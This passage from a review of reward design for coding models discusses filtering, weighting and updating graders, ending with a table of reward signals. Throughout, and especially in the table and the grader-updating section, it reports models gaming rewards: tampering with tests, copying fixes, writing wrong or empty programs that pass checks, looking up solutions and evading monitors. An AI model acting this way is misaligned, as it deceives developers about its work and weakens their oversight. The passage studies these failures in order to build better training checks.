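For tasks with no tests, Masud and colleagues suggest using the closest available substitute, such as similarity to a reference solution, and checking that it predicts success. They warn against treating the substitute as evidence of correctness. A developer may still be able to find a partial test. For example, if the task is to reorganize a program without changing what it does, the project's existing tests can show whether it still behaves as before, and the quality score can then count only for patches that pass them. Rewritten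 documentation has no such test, so someone has to read it.

### Filtering tasks and outputs

A developer can also use one signal to choose what the model trains on and the other to reward it. The Qwen team did this by auditing training tasks for unclear instructions and mismatched tests before using the tests as a reward. In the four-patch example, an audit that caught the unfair test would remove the whole task, so C would no longer be penalized, but the model would also lose the chance to learn from A.

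Filtering outputs works on individual patches. A developer could keep only the patches that pass the tests and have a quality of at least 0.8, which here leaves only A, and train the model to imitate them. If C was actually valid, the model would miss a good example but wouldn't learn to avoid it, whereas GRPO would make C less likely.

Kadam compared filtering with two other ways of using tests and analyzer warnings to train the same model, the 31B version of Gemma 4:

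- Imitation training used only programs that passed the tests without any warnings.
- Preference training used pairs of passing programs and taught the model to prefer the one with fewer warnings.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed without warnings.

He then had each trained model write four programs per task and kept the best. The original model had 19.2 issues per 1,000 lines under the same procedure. Imitation lowered this to 16.7, preference training to 15.1 and reinforcement learning to 12.9. But a language-model judge rated all four versions about equally, between 4.48 and 4.54 out of 5. Imitation may therefore be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't fully trust the analyzer.

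### Who decides how much quality is worth?

Robeyns and Aitchison gave quality slightly more weight than the other parts of the reward. Maintainers of a payment system would presumably never accept tidier code that fails tests, while someone writing a single-use script might not care about tidiness at all.

Masud and colleagues note that none of the systems they surveyed uses a Pareto comparison, which ranks one patch above another only if it is at least as good on every signal and better on at least one. This rule ranks patch A above the other three and patch D below them, but it does not rank B against C. Someone has to choose between those two, and the project's maintainers are better placed to do so than the team training the model.

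Maintainers would probably find it easier to name the faults that would stop them from merging a patch than to choose between weights of 0.3 and 0.5. FrontierCode's blocking criteria list such faults. Liu and colleagues' results also support this approach, since making one reward depend on another changed the model's priorities more reliably than adjusting weights did. Weights could then balance smaller concerns, such as documentation and brevity.

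GRPO can use different criteria for different projects, but dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards removes some of the maintainers' preferences. When all patches pass and differ only in quality, a quality weight of 0.05 in one project has the same effect on the model as a weight of 0.5 in another.

### Updating the graders

The Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a grader should be cheap enough to use in training, reflect what people want, and be hard for the model to exploit. The paper describes tests as cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but says they cover little of what people want. Language-model judges are also cheap and cover more, but a model can learn to exploit them. Expert review is accurate and hard to exploit, but too expensive to use at scale. The paper is too optimistic about expert review, because evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment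 often approved incorrect programs.

The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. New patterns were added to the team's monitor during training as the model found new shortcuts, and Cursor changed its rewards after Composer learned to avoid negative ones. Combining signals makes such updates more important, because a model can exploit whichever grader is weaker.

Updating a grader makes it harder to measure progress. If the average reward falls after an update, the model may be worse or the grader may be stricter. Model developers therefore need a separate check that stays the same and isn't used in training. Masud and colleagues recommend tracking how well a signal that is easy to collect agrees with a more trustworthy one throughout training, and testing what each part of the reward contributes to the final result.

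Expert review is affordable as a check on the reward. Blind review of 100 patches from each of ten saved versions of a model would take 1,000 verdicts, whereas rewarding every attempt would take millions. If the reward rises between versions but maintainers don't approve more of the patches, the grader probably needs to change. The maintainers' objections can suggest new criteria, but their verdicts should stay out of the reward so that they remain an independent check.

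The main cases in which researchers tested or proposed a signal differ greatly in how well anyone has checked them:

| Signal | What it missed | How models exploited it | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone (METR; *The Verification Horizon*) | Code quality and untested bugs | Copied existing fixes and tampered with tests | Maintainers' blind review, in METR's study |
| Two easy tests standing in for human approval (Wen and colleagues) | Subtle errors | Wrote wrong programs that passed evaluators' own tests | The full set of tests |
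| Tests and speed (Chambon and colleagues) | Readability and structure | Wrote fast but wrong programs when the rewards were added | None for readability or structure |
| Several analyzers (Robeyns and Aitchison) | Misleading type annotations | No clear case, but one model lost correctness | Blind human comparison |
| Type checker (Yao and colleagues) | Names, structure and duplicated code | Wrote empty programs when quality was the only reward | Kadam's retest, with no clear gain over best-of-*n* |
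| Reward model trained partly on commits (Paul and colleagues) | The rest of the project and rejected changes | Unknown, since nobody has trained a coding model with it | An older benchmark, with much lower accuracy on readability |
| Maintainers' rubrics (Lu and colleagues) | Possibly good solutions that the maintainer didn't foresee | Consulted sources containing the solution | No blind review by other maintainers |
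| Static judge of web pages (*The Verification Horizon*) | Whether buttons and menus work | Wrote longer code | Human comparisons, with poor agreement on individual pages |
| Users' reactions (Jackson and colleagues) | Maintenance costs that appear months later | Made invalid tool calls and asked needless questions | None; the A/B test used similar reactions |
| Later changes by an agent (Trivedi and Schmitt) | Poor structure, when judged by pass rates | Unknown, since nobody has used it as a reward | No comparison with human developers |
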